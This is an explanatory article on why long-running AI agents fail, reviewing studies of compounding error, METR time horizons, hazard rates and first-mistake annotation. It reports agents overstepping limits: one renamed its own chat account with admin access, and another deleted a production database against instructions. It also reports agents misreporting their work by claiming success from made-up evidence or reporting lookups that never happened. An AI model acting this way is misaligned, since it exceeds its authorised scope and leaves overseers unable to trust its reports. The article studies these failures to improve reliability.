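# Why long-running AI agents fail unpredictably, and how to make them more predictable

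## What a long-running agent is and what counts as failure

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions it chooses. After each action, the model reads the result and chooses the next one. People use agents to write and test code, manage databases, analyse data and handle customer requests. An agent is long-running when its result depends on keeping track of its work, or on recovering from errors, over many steps that no person checks one by one. In such a run, a mistake can go unnoticed for a long time, and some mistakes change things outside the run. Researchers who study how often this happens, and whether it could have been predicted, borrow much of their vocabulary from older work on dependable computing.

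*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recounts a recorded run that shows the problem on a small scale. The run comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It had an administrator's login to the chat, and it used this to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes without the repository copied and with the account still under its new name.

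### The agent loop

The software around the model is called the harness. At the start of each step, it assembles a block of text containing general instructions, the task, a description of each available tool (a browser, a command line, a chat client) and the record of the run so far. The model reads this text and writes a continuation, usually some reasoning followed by a request to use one tool, such as opening the page that lists the chat's users. The model can only write text, so the harness parses the request, checks it against any permissions the developers have set, runs it and captures the result, which may be the text of the page, an error message or nothing. The harness adds the result to the record and the next step begins. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer instead of a tool request, or when the harness ends the run because its budget of steps, time or money has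 run out.

In the usual design, the model carries nothing over from one step to the next, so the text that the harness supplies at each step has to include everything the model needs. That text has a maximum length, called the context window. When a long run's record outgrows the window, the harness has to drop or shorten part of it.

Some tool calls only fetch information. Others have side effects, which are changes outside the agent's own record that remain after the step ends, such as a new file, a renamed account or a delivered message. The harness can edit that record, but it cannot unsend a delivered message.

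The full record of a run is its trajectory. Wang, Wen and colleagues write it as a sequence x₀, a₀, o₁, x₁, …, x_T, where x is the state of the agent and its surroundings, a is an action and o is the result that the agent observes. The agent works from the observed results and never sees the whole of x, so its record can stop matching the world. The trajectory of the renamed-account run is a log of 201 events, 98 of which are agent actions.

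Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe much the same loop in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* and point out that a failure can begin at any stage, including in the harness. When Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent coordinates several others, they found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had crashed a call by the coordinating agent. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the data blamed one agent or another in all 25. When we say "the agent failed", then, "the agent" means the model and the harness together, and the final answer alone may not show which of them went wrong.

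### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines failure, error and fault in ways that apply fairly well to agents. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, or what an analyst judges to be the cause.

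In the renamed-account run, Wang, Wen and colleagues locate the fault in the step where the agent chose to rename an account instead of searching the directory for Alex Turner. The resulting errors were a wrong name in the chat's user list and, after the misdirected message, a false statement in the agent's record that Alex had received the question. The failure was that the repository was missing and the server never started.

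Many errors never lead to a failure, as Avižienis and colleagues stress. The agent could have finished the job with the false statement still in its record if the wrong colleague had replied with the repository's location. It could also have checked who had received its message and sent a second one. Two of its later observations contained evidence of the mistake, but the agent never used it. An engineer who counts only failures misses the errors that happened to do no harm this time, and with them a chance to notice a problem before it causes a failure.

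The definition of a fault leaves room for reasonable disagreement about where the fault lies. One could go back a step further than Wang, Wen and colleagues do and blame whoever gave an administrator's login to an agent whose task was to ask a question. Both accounts fit the record, but theirs leads to a better model or better instructions as the repair, while the other leads to a login with fewer permissions.

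What counts as a failure depends on what the task required, and a task usually requires more than its stated outcome. Wang, Wen and colleagues split a task specification into four parts: the outcome (G), the conditions that must stay true throughout (I), the set of authorized actions, or scope (A), and a budget (B). The agent completes the task if G holds at the end. It completes the task compliantly only if every action was also in A and the conditions in I held throughout. It terminates safely if it stops or hands the matter to a person in a way that the specification allows. The renamed-account run failed in two ways. It did not achieve G, and the rename was outside A because the task gave no authority to change the user directory. The rename would still have been a failure if the agent had then copied the repository and started the server successfully.

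Avižienis and colleagues count a system as failing if it meets its written specification but the specification did not describe what the system was for. An agent that does exactly what a badly worded request says can therefore fail because of a fault in the request.

### What makes a run long

The renamed-account run is fairly long by number of actions, at 98, but modest by clock time, at 22 minutes. It made only two changes outside the agent, the rename and the message, and those two did the damage. Wang, Wen and colleagues add other possible measures of length, including the number of tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), participating agents and separate sessions. Test designers have made runs long by different measures. Runs in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple. RE-Bench, a set of AI research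 tasks, instead sets a clock-time budget of up to eight hours.

Step counts can overstate a task's length because an agent in trouble takes more steps. In the renamed-account run, more than four fifths of the actions were waiting. Wang, Bai and colleagues instead define a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of useful actions that a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, however many clicks a real agent makes. If an agent takes 50 actions because it keeps failing at one part of a simple task, the task is still short even though the run is long. Wang, Bai and colleagues also count the decision points in a task's branches, since a plan of the form "if A, do B, otherwise do C, then merge the results" is more demanding than a straight sequence.

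No set number of steps separates long tasks from short ones. Wang, Bai and colleagues note that agents controlling a simulated robot can fail on tasks of only a few sequential actions, while web agents cope well with similar numbers. It therefore works better to define long-running agents by their dependence on kept state and on recovery from errors than by a step threshold.

Skilled-human time is how long a competent person would need for a task. The research organization METR bases its "time horizons" on this measure. It reflects how demanding the task is, but an agent may finish a task that takes a person five hours in far less time, or spend all night on one that takes a person ten minutes.

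The most direct figures on how long agents run without human intervention come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed the company's coding agent, Claude Code. It timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. These figures cover interactive sessions with one product and predate most of this year's models, so the longest turns may well be longer now.

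Later data show more work going to agents but are less informative about single runs. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026, the heaviest one per cent of users inside the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of work a day with its agent Codex, which requires running several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that among individual Codex users outside the company, the share who had submitted at least one task estimated to take a skilled person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of the year. An automated classifier made those estimates, and the figure doesn't measure whether Codex did the tasks well.

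People often intervene during long tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports at least one human intervention in over half of its researchers' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. The typical run in 2026 still seems to be short and supervised. Long unattended runs are a small but probably growing share.

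### Reliability, consistency, predictability and safety

An agent's success rate estimates its reliability, the probability that it does what was asked under stated conditions. An agent that correctly files 95 of 100 ordinary expense claims has an estimated reliability of 95% for ordinary expense claims, but that figure doesn't measure its reliability for claims in a foreign currency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "reliability" for a family of properties measured separately from the success rate. Wang, Wen and colleagues call that family "dependability" and keep "reliability" for task completion.

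Consistency is how similar an agent's outcomes and actions are when it repeats the same task. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. One always handles refunds correctly and always fails at exchanges, while the other succeeds on about half its attempts at either. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes by measuring the success rate p on each task over repeated runs, then averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks. The first agent scores 1 because p is 1 or 0 on every task, and the second scores about 0 because p is near one half on every task. The two agents are equally reliable, but the first agent's owner can avoid its failures by not assigning it exchanges.

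An agent is predictable if someone can tell beforehand whether a run will fail, and in what way. Rabanser and colleagues approximate this using the agent's stated confidence. If an agent succeeds on 80% of its tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help identify which tasks failed. Their measure subtracts from 1 the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (success counts as 1, failure as 0), which gives this agent 1 − (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64) = 0.84. An agent with the same success rate that reported full confidence on its successes and none on its failures would score 1. Rabanser and colleagues asked for the confidence after the agent had finished, which helps a person decide whether to accept the work but is too late to stop an email sent during a long run.

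Safety, in the narrow sense that fits honest mistakes, means how bad the consequences are when things go wrong. An agent that updates patient records and stops to ask whenever two entries disagree might finish only four jobs in ten but never write a wrong entry. It is unreliable but quite safe. An agent that finishes 99 jobs in 100 and deletes the database on the remaining one is reliable but unsafe. Rabanser and colleagues compute safety by multiplying the probability of breaking a rule by the average severity of the breach, then subtracting the result from 1. Low-severity breaches have a weight of 0.25 and high-severity breaches a weight of 1. They leave safety out of their overall average because averaging would hide rare disasters. The safety score has some of the same problem, since it is 0.99 both for high-severity breaches in 1% of tasks and for low-severity breaches in 4%, though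 few people would consider the two equally bad.

### High-stakes environments

How much these properties matter depends on where the agent works. An environment is high-stakes when an agent's actions there can have effects that are very hard or impossible to undo, and that arrive before a person could realistically step in. An agent that drafts large payments for a clerk to release doesn't meet the second condition, because the clerk can stop a payment. An agent working quickly in a disposable copy of a database may finish before anyone can step in, but the copy can be replaced. The same commands on the live database would meet both conditions, as when the software company Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database against instructions.

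Because of the second condition, the same success rate can be fine in one job and alarming in another. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its output before it takes effect, but unacceptable when it acts without that review.

Irreversible actions look rare in current use. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls through its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, and that 73% had a person involved in some way. Claude classified the calls, judging each one in isolation. A rate per call is also easy to misread when runs are long. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a run of 98 actions would contain 0.8 of them on average, but they surely cluster in certain jobs, so many runs contain none and some contain several.

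Humans were also less involved in harder work, with some involvement in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest ones. Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Experienced Claude Code users had mostly changed how they supervise. They let the agent proceed without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newcomers, but interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This approach works well for an error that builds up over several minutes, but helps much less with a rename that takes effect in a single step.

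## How the chance of failure grows with the length of a run

Suppose that at every step, an agent has the same probability e of making a mistake that ruins the run, whatever happened at earlier steps. It gets through one step with probability 1 − e, through two with probability (1 − e)², and through n with

success = (1 − e)^n.

If any wrong step ruins the run, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 37% of its 100-step runs. At 99.9% per step, it completes 90% of them, but only 37% of 1,000-step runs. Doubling the length of a run squares the chance of success, so the 99% agent completes 13% of 200-step runs. To succeed nine times in ten, an agent can make at most about one mistake per 1,000 steps if its runs have 100 steps, and one per 10,000 if they have 1,000.

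The formula is easy to misapply because many errors do no harm. If an agent goes wrong at one step in 100 but repairs nine out of ten of those errors in time, e is 0.1%, not 1%, and the agent finishes 90% of its 100-step runs. Repairing nine out of ten errors helps exactly as much as making a tenth as many. Likewise, n should leave out steps that carry no risk, such as the waiting in the renamed-account run.

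### The half-life model

Nobody can count the risky steps in a job before an agent attempts it, so researchers often measure a job's length by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and ran AI agents on the same tasks. They then estimated each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed half the time. The horizon was around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and for leading models it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

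Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the compounding formula works for these tasks if human minutes take the place of steps. The agent then has a constant hazard rate: its chance of failing in the next minute of work, given no failure so far, never changes. Success falls with task length t in the way that a radioactive isotope decays, and the 50% horizon, T50, is the half-life:

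success = 2^(−t/T50).

Setting success equal to a required reliability p and solving for t gives the longest task that the agent can do at that reliability:

T_p = T50 × log₂(1/p).

An agent with a half-life of 16 hours can complete 5.2-hour tasks with 80% reliability, 2.4-hour tasks with 90% and 14-minute tasks with 99%. At 99.9%, it can complete only tasks shorter than a minute and a half.

Ord uses the model to explain why an agent that can do a one-day job is less likely to complete a two-day one. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing the two-day job. This holds only if the job requires both days' work to succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a wrong answer to one doesn't affect the others.

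The evidence for the model was fairly informal. Ord drew exponential curves over the results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's curves, which have an extra parameter. He had not yet compared the fits statistically. The model also didn't fit the people in the data, who succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard would give 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, but he halves the success rate each time the length doubles, and his model squares it.) People may be better at repairing their mistakes. Ord points out that the human results could also come from averaging over people of different ability.

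### METR's horizons at 50% and 80%

The half-life model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR publishes both horizons, so the prediction is easy to check. Ord quotes the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *tdko's Shortform* (2025), on the forum LessWrong, relays those for GPT-5. METR added figures for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard is constant | METR's 80% horizon |
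|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | at least 5 h 09 min | 3 h 06 min |

All three agents have shorter 80% horizons than the model predicts. The gap for Mythos Preview is weak evidence on its own, because METR's interval for its 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. A half-life of 9.6 hours, which is within that interval, would fit the 80% figure exactly. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. One reason is that METR (2026) had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the length of the rest.

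For each agent, METR gets both horizons from a single logistic curve, fitted to success on all the tasks against the logarithm of human time. The horizons are the times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. The gap between them therefore depends on the curve's slope, which in turn depends on the fitting method. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted the GPT-5 runs with a different procedure and got a slope that implies a ratio of about 0.29, much closer to Ord's 0.32 than to METR's 0.18.

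Tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for an agent, so even a perfect fit would mix differences between tasks with the agent's reliability on each one. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, around GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore mostly describes which tasks the agent can do, not its chance of success on each task.

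Differences of this kind could produce the whole gap for Mythos Preview. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 120 hours and the other half 4.5 hours. At a length of 16 hours, the agent succeeds on 91% of the easier tasks and 9% of the harder ones, or 50% overall. Its overall success rate is 80% at a little over three hours, close to METR's figure, even though the hazard on each task is constant. These half-lives are invented to fit, but they show how little we can infer from the ratio of the horizons about what happens within a run.

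Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty for AI barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Within the flat stretch, doubling a task's length also lowers the chance of success much less than squaring that chance would.

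*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest evaluations. The evaluations added more open-ended work and tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

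Horizons on benchmark tasks may also overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) argues that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real internal research tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. A published horizon is therefore an unreliable guide to how long a job an agent can handle in a particular company.

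### Whether the hazard changes during a task

In February 2026, Ord withdrew his constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, success = exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37.

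For the same 50% horizon, a lower k means more failures on short tasks and fewer on very long ones. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the half-life model gives an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. With k = 0.6, these shrink to 2 hours 25 minutes and about 50 seconds. In that case, someone who used the half-life model to choose short, safe jobs for an agent would badly overestimate its reliability.

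The data aren't enough to determine which curve to use for high-reliability horizons. Ord reports that METR's log-logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result considerably.

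Zhao accepts the shape of the fitted curves but rejects the conclusion that the hazard falls within a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant hazard, also produces a curve with k below 1, as Ord noted in a footnote to his 2025 paper. Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve whose 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon is equally consistent with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, so more data of the same kind wouldn't show which is true.

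Running the same task twice might show whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling over the course of a task. If it is constant, the chance that two independent runs both succeed equals the chance that one run would survive a task twice as long. The task length at which both runs succeed half the time should then be half the ordinary 50% horizon. If the hazard rises during a task, two short runs are safer than one run twice as long, so this length should be more than half the ordinary horizon. If the hazard falls, it should be less than half.

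Zhao applied this test to METR's records and found no model whose 95% interval lay entirely in the range for a falling hazard. When only pairs of runs launched at different times were compared, the intervals for the five strongest models in METR's older dataset lay entirely in the range for a rising hazard. The same was true of three of the five models in the newer dataset that allowed this comparison. This result disappeared for all ten leading models when the analysis was restricted to tasks on which METR had actually timed people. Zhao also cites an estimate that the 50% horizon for succeeding in four out of four attempts is about 2.3 times shorter than the horizon for a single attempt, whereas a constant hazard would make it four times shorter.

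These results are decent evidence against treating the declining hazard as established, but weak evidence that the hazard rises. The test assumes that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a longer task. If it doesn't, the same results could mean that difficulty for agents grows faster than the time humans need. Zhao did not correct for the large number of intervals, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, though Zhao reports checking the proofs and results. A better experiment, which Zhao suggests, would run agents repeatedly on the same task cut off at several lengths.

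### Clustered errors

The compounding formula also assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. Rahman and colleagues measured an error rate of 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. If w is the overall share of wrong steps in a long run, then

w = 0.030 × (1 − w) + 0.404 × w,

which gives w = 4.8%.

The first step of a 28-step run is correct with probability 95.2%, and each later step is correct with probability 97% if the step before it was. The chance of an error-free run is therefore 0.952 × 0.97^27, or about 42%. If errors occurred at the same average rate but independently, the chance would be 0.952^28, or about 25%. The ratio between the two grows with length. At 100 steps, 4.7% of runs are error-free when errors cluster, compared with 0.7% when they are independent.

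When errors cluster, the same number of errors occurs in fewer runs. Both kinds of agent average 1.3 wrong steps per 28-step run, but among runs with at least one error, the average is 2.3 with clustering and 1.8 without it. A developer who uses the average error rate from the logs of an agent with clustered errors in the formula will expect too few clean runs. The correct rate to use is the error rate after a correct step, which is 3.0% here. The share of clean runs still falls geometrically as runs get longer.

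An agent can recover from some errors, so a run doesn't have to be clean to succeed. Clustering makes recovery harder, because an agent that has just made an error is over 13 times as likely to make another. But clustering can either raise or lower the overall success rate, depending on how often a single error ruins the task.

### Measured success on short and long tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) measured the decline directly in *Beyond pass@1*. They wrote 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing, and sorted them by the estimated time a person would need into short (up to five minutes), medium (five to 30), long (30 to 120) and very long (over 120). Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, giving 23,392 completed runs. In the plain harness, mean success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium and 50.5% on long ones, then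 rose slightly to 52.1% on very long ones.

The decline depended heavily on the kind of work. On a score that gives partial credit for completed subtasks, coding fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones and web research from 0.80 to 0.63, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. The number of actions probably explains much of this difference. An agent can read in a few steps what takes a person an hour, so a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a coding task that takes a person as long.

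Models that performed similarly on short tasks sometimes performed very differently on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded on 74.7% of short tasks and Qwen3 30B on 75.8%, but on very long tasks their success rates were 54.5% and 34.3%. The models are well behind the current frontier, so these rates are weak evidence about today's best agents. The harness also stopped runs that used more than 120,000 input tokens. Long tasks are more likely to reach that limit, so some of the measured decline may come from the limit rather than from mistakes.

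Khanal and colleagues claim that success falls faster than geometrically as tasks get longer. Their geometric baseline squares a model's success rate on short tasks to predict its rate on medium tasks, and raises it to the fourth power for long tasks. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 22.2% of long tasks, below the predicted 33.0%, and Mistral Nemo succeeded on 12.1% of medium tasks, below the predicted 28.6%.

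Those two examples are not typical. On long tasks, eight of the ten models beat the prediction, including Mistral Nemo, which scores 12.1% against a predicted 8.2%. The claim fits the results better on medium tasks, where six models fall below the prediction. But success rates drop steeply at first and then level off, which is the opposite of what one would expect if risk accumulated ever faster during long runs. Geometric decay also cannot explain the levelling off between long and very long tasks.

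The exponents of 2 and 4 are also doubtful. Judging by the upper limits of the duration groups, medium tasks take humans six times as long as short ones and long tasks take 24 times as long, so exponents based on human time would be nearer 6 and 24. With those exponents, the models would appear to do far better than a geometric decline predicts. Exponents of 2 and 4 roughly match the numbers of steps in the paper's coding examples (four to six, eight to 15, and 15 to 25), but those counts don't carry over to document work. Each group also contains different tasks, so differences in difficulty affect the comparison.

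Positive correlation between errors makes an error-free run more likely, though Khanal and colleagues use it to explain the supposed faster decay. If two steps each fail with probability e, the chance that both succeed is (1 − e)² plus the covariance of the two failures, so a positive correlation raises it. The derivation in their appendix has the correlation lowering it.

GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing one subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones. Very long tasks may be harder from the start. That explanation is simpler than the idea that early mistakes persist, and it fits the result at least as well. If it's right, much of the decline isn't due to accumulated errors.

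The paper's other main claim is that long tasks amplify the variance of the strongest models' results. Its "variance amplification factor" divides the variance of success on long and very long tasks by the variance on short and medium ones. Outcomes that are either success or failure have a variance of p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is largest at p = 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. The published success rates alone are therefore enough to estimate the factor:

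| Model | Success, short and medium | Success, long and very long | Ratio of p(1 − p) | Published factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 2.44 | 2.60 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.4% | 81.8% | 2.82 | 2.48 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Mistral 24B | 63.0% | 59.9% | 1.03 | 1.02 |
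| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.1% | 44.6% | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 30B | 62.8% | 26.6% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Nemo | 31.8% | 13.8% | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

The match is close enough that the factor adds little information beyond the success rates. Variance grows for strong models, whose success rates start near 100% and fall towards 50%, and shrinks for weak models, whose rates start below 50% and fall towards zero. Khanal and colleagues recognise that near-zero success leaves no variance to amplify, but they still advise choosing models with both high success on long tasks and a high factor. That advice would penalise a model that succeeded on 94% of tasks at every length, because its factor would be only 1.

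They also recommend splitting long tasks into short segments, and expect this to lift DeepSeek V3 from its 79.8% on very long tasks towards its 92.9% on short ones. But every segment has to succeed. Three segments at 92.9% each give 80%, and four give 74%, so splitting alone gains nothing here. Splitting starts to help when something checks each segment and the agent can redo the ones that failed.

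## How a first mistake turns into a failed run

In one run on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository failed without printing anything, and the agent treated the lack of output as success. It then wrote every page in the wrong directory. No error appeared until step 23, when it tried to commit the finished site and Git, the version-control program, returned an error because the directory was not a repository.

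*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three moments in this run: the decisive error (step 2), the point after which the agent never got back on course (step 6) and the first visible sign of trouble (step 23). The paper marks the same moments in 1,184 failed Terminal-Bench runs by seven models in three harnesses. The medians were steps 7, 12 and 16, and the median run length was 27 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked each one against the full trajectory.

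The second moment, the point of no return, is the point after which the agent did not recover, though recovery may still have been possible. In the website run, for example, moving the finished pages into the repository at step 24 might still have worked. In the median run, only one step separated the decisive error from the point of no return, but in 44% of runs the gap was three steps or more.

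The most common cause, at 31% of decisive errors, was an assumption that the agent never checked. In another run, the command line returned an error saying that `sudo`, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, did not exist. The agent concluded, without checking, that it lacked permission to create a shared directory where the task required it, so it created the directory somewhere else. Each later step made sense given that conclusion.

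### How people marked the first mistakes

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of what follows a mistake. It covers 2,518 runs of three kinds. In the 565 coding runs, which averaged 28 steps, agents tried to fix reported bugs in real software. The 1,851 Terminal-Bench runs, which the paper calls computer use, averaged 33 steps. In the 102 science runs, which averaged 10 steps, agents analysed biological data.

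Two people independently looked for the first mistake in every run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. Reading a file therefore didn't count, nor did an error visible only in hindsight. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was. For coding and computer use, the researchers also took labels for every step from existing datasets and checked them.

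One of those datasets, CodeTracer, also supplied 71% of the trajectories that Zhao, Li and colleagues used, so where the two studies agree, it is partly because they share runs. The coding and computer-use runs come from models that are more than a year old, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.

### After the first mistake

In 69.5% of the runs with a first mistake, the agent never solved the task. In 38.5%, its written reasoning never acknowledged the mistake, and in 72.6%, it carried on regardless, either by taking new actions or by declaring the task done. Rahman and colleagues call the combination of all three a failure signature, but it occurred in only 13.7% of these runs. The 69.5% figure comes from human labels and the benchmarks' own scoring, while the 38.5% and 72.6% figures rely on an AI judge that read the agent's reasoning.

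A recovery rate depends heavily on how serious an error has to be before it counts. On Terminal-Bench, Zhao, Li and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs had recovered from at least one error. Rahman and colleagues used the same benchmark and many of the same trajectories, but marked a mistake in only 23% of successful runs. The 69.5% figure therefore applies to fairly serious mistakes, and leaves out the small ones that agents often make and fix.

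Agents rarely stopped once a run had gone wrong. In the failed runs that Zhao, Li and colleagues studied, only 18% ended soon after the point of no return. In 24%, the agent noticed a problem but kept trying to fix the wrong thing, and these repairs accounted for 39% of all the steps agents took after that point. In 26%, the agent claimed success based on made-up evidence, usually starting at or after the point of no return.

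This helps explain why so many failures are silent. Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of failed coding and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct (83.5% in one of their figures). Someone who read only the end of those logs would see nothing wrong.

In about 43% of all failed runs, the annotators marked every step as correct, so there was no identifiable first mistake. The paper attributes this to failure building up gradually, which may be true of many of these runs. But the annotators may also have missed a mistake, or the agent may have made sensible choices on a task that was beyond its ability, and the labels aren't enough to determine which happened.

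These runs also inflate the count of silent failures, because a run with no wrong step can't end on a wrong step. Excluding them, we estimate from the published counts that around 70% of the remaining failed runs still ended on a correct-looking step.

### Why coding agents recover more often

After a first mistake, coding agents still solved the task in 72% of runs, while computer-use agents did so in only 19%. Coding agents did better even though they overlooked the mistake when reasoning in 76% of cases, whereas computer-use agents usually noticed theirs.

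Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from the environment. Suppose a coding agent edits the wrong function. When it runs the project's tests, one fails and prints the file and line where the program broke. The agent changes the code and runs the tests again, and a pass confirms that the repair worked. The agent doesn't have to recognize that its earlier reasoning was wrong. An agent that puts a shared directory in the wrong place gets no such feedback, because the command succeeds and prints nothing. Even if the agent suspects a problem, it may have no way to confirm a fix.

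Noticing a mistake also made almost no difference within either kind of work. The recovery rates of agents that noticed and agents that didn't were within two points of each other in both coding and computer use. (Pooling the two makes noticing look harmful, because most of the noticing happened in computer use, where recovery is rare anyway.)

By the published counts, coding runs succeeded 72% of the time when they had a marked mistake and roughly 78% when they had none. Computer-use runs succeeded 19% of the time with a marked mistake and about 50% without one. So a mistake seems to lower the chance of success only slightly in coding but a great deal in computer use, as expected from the feedback explanation.

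I don't think feedback explains the whole gap, though. Computer-use agents failed about half of the runs in which nobody could find a mistake, which suggests that their tasks were harder. Agents working in a command line also get feedback, since command lines print plenty of error messages. The paper calls its recovery results and its comparisons between kinds of work "directional". A better test would be to give coding agents the same tasks with and without the project's tests and measure how much recovery falls without them.

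### Evidence that agents had and didn't use

Feedback helps only if it changes what the agent does next. Wang, Wen and colleagues, whose renamed-account run opened the first section, studied how often feedback did this in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, they identified the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, then checked whether anything in the trajectory contradicted that fault before the run failed.

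In the 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection that was the study's main source, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the faults were bad decisions made with adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that never took place, or giving a tool a placeholder instead of a real file path, after which the tool reported success. Failures became visible a median of 8.5 steps after a misread result, compared with five steps after a fabricated one.

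People had already labeled a decisive step in each of the 88 runs. In 37 of them, Wang, Wen and colleagues identified the fault at an earlier point, usually because the plan or the list of known facts already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. Fixing only the decisive step would leave that assumption in place.

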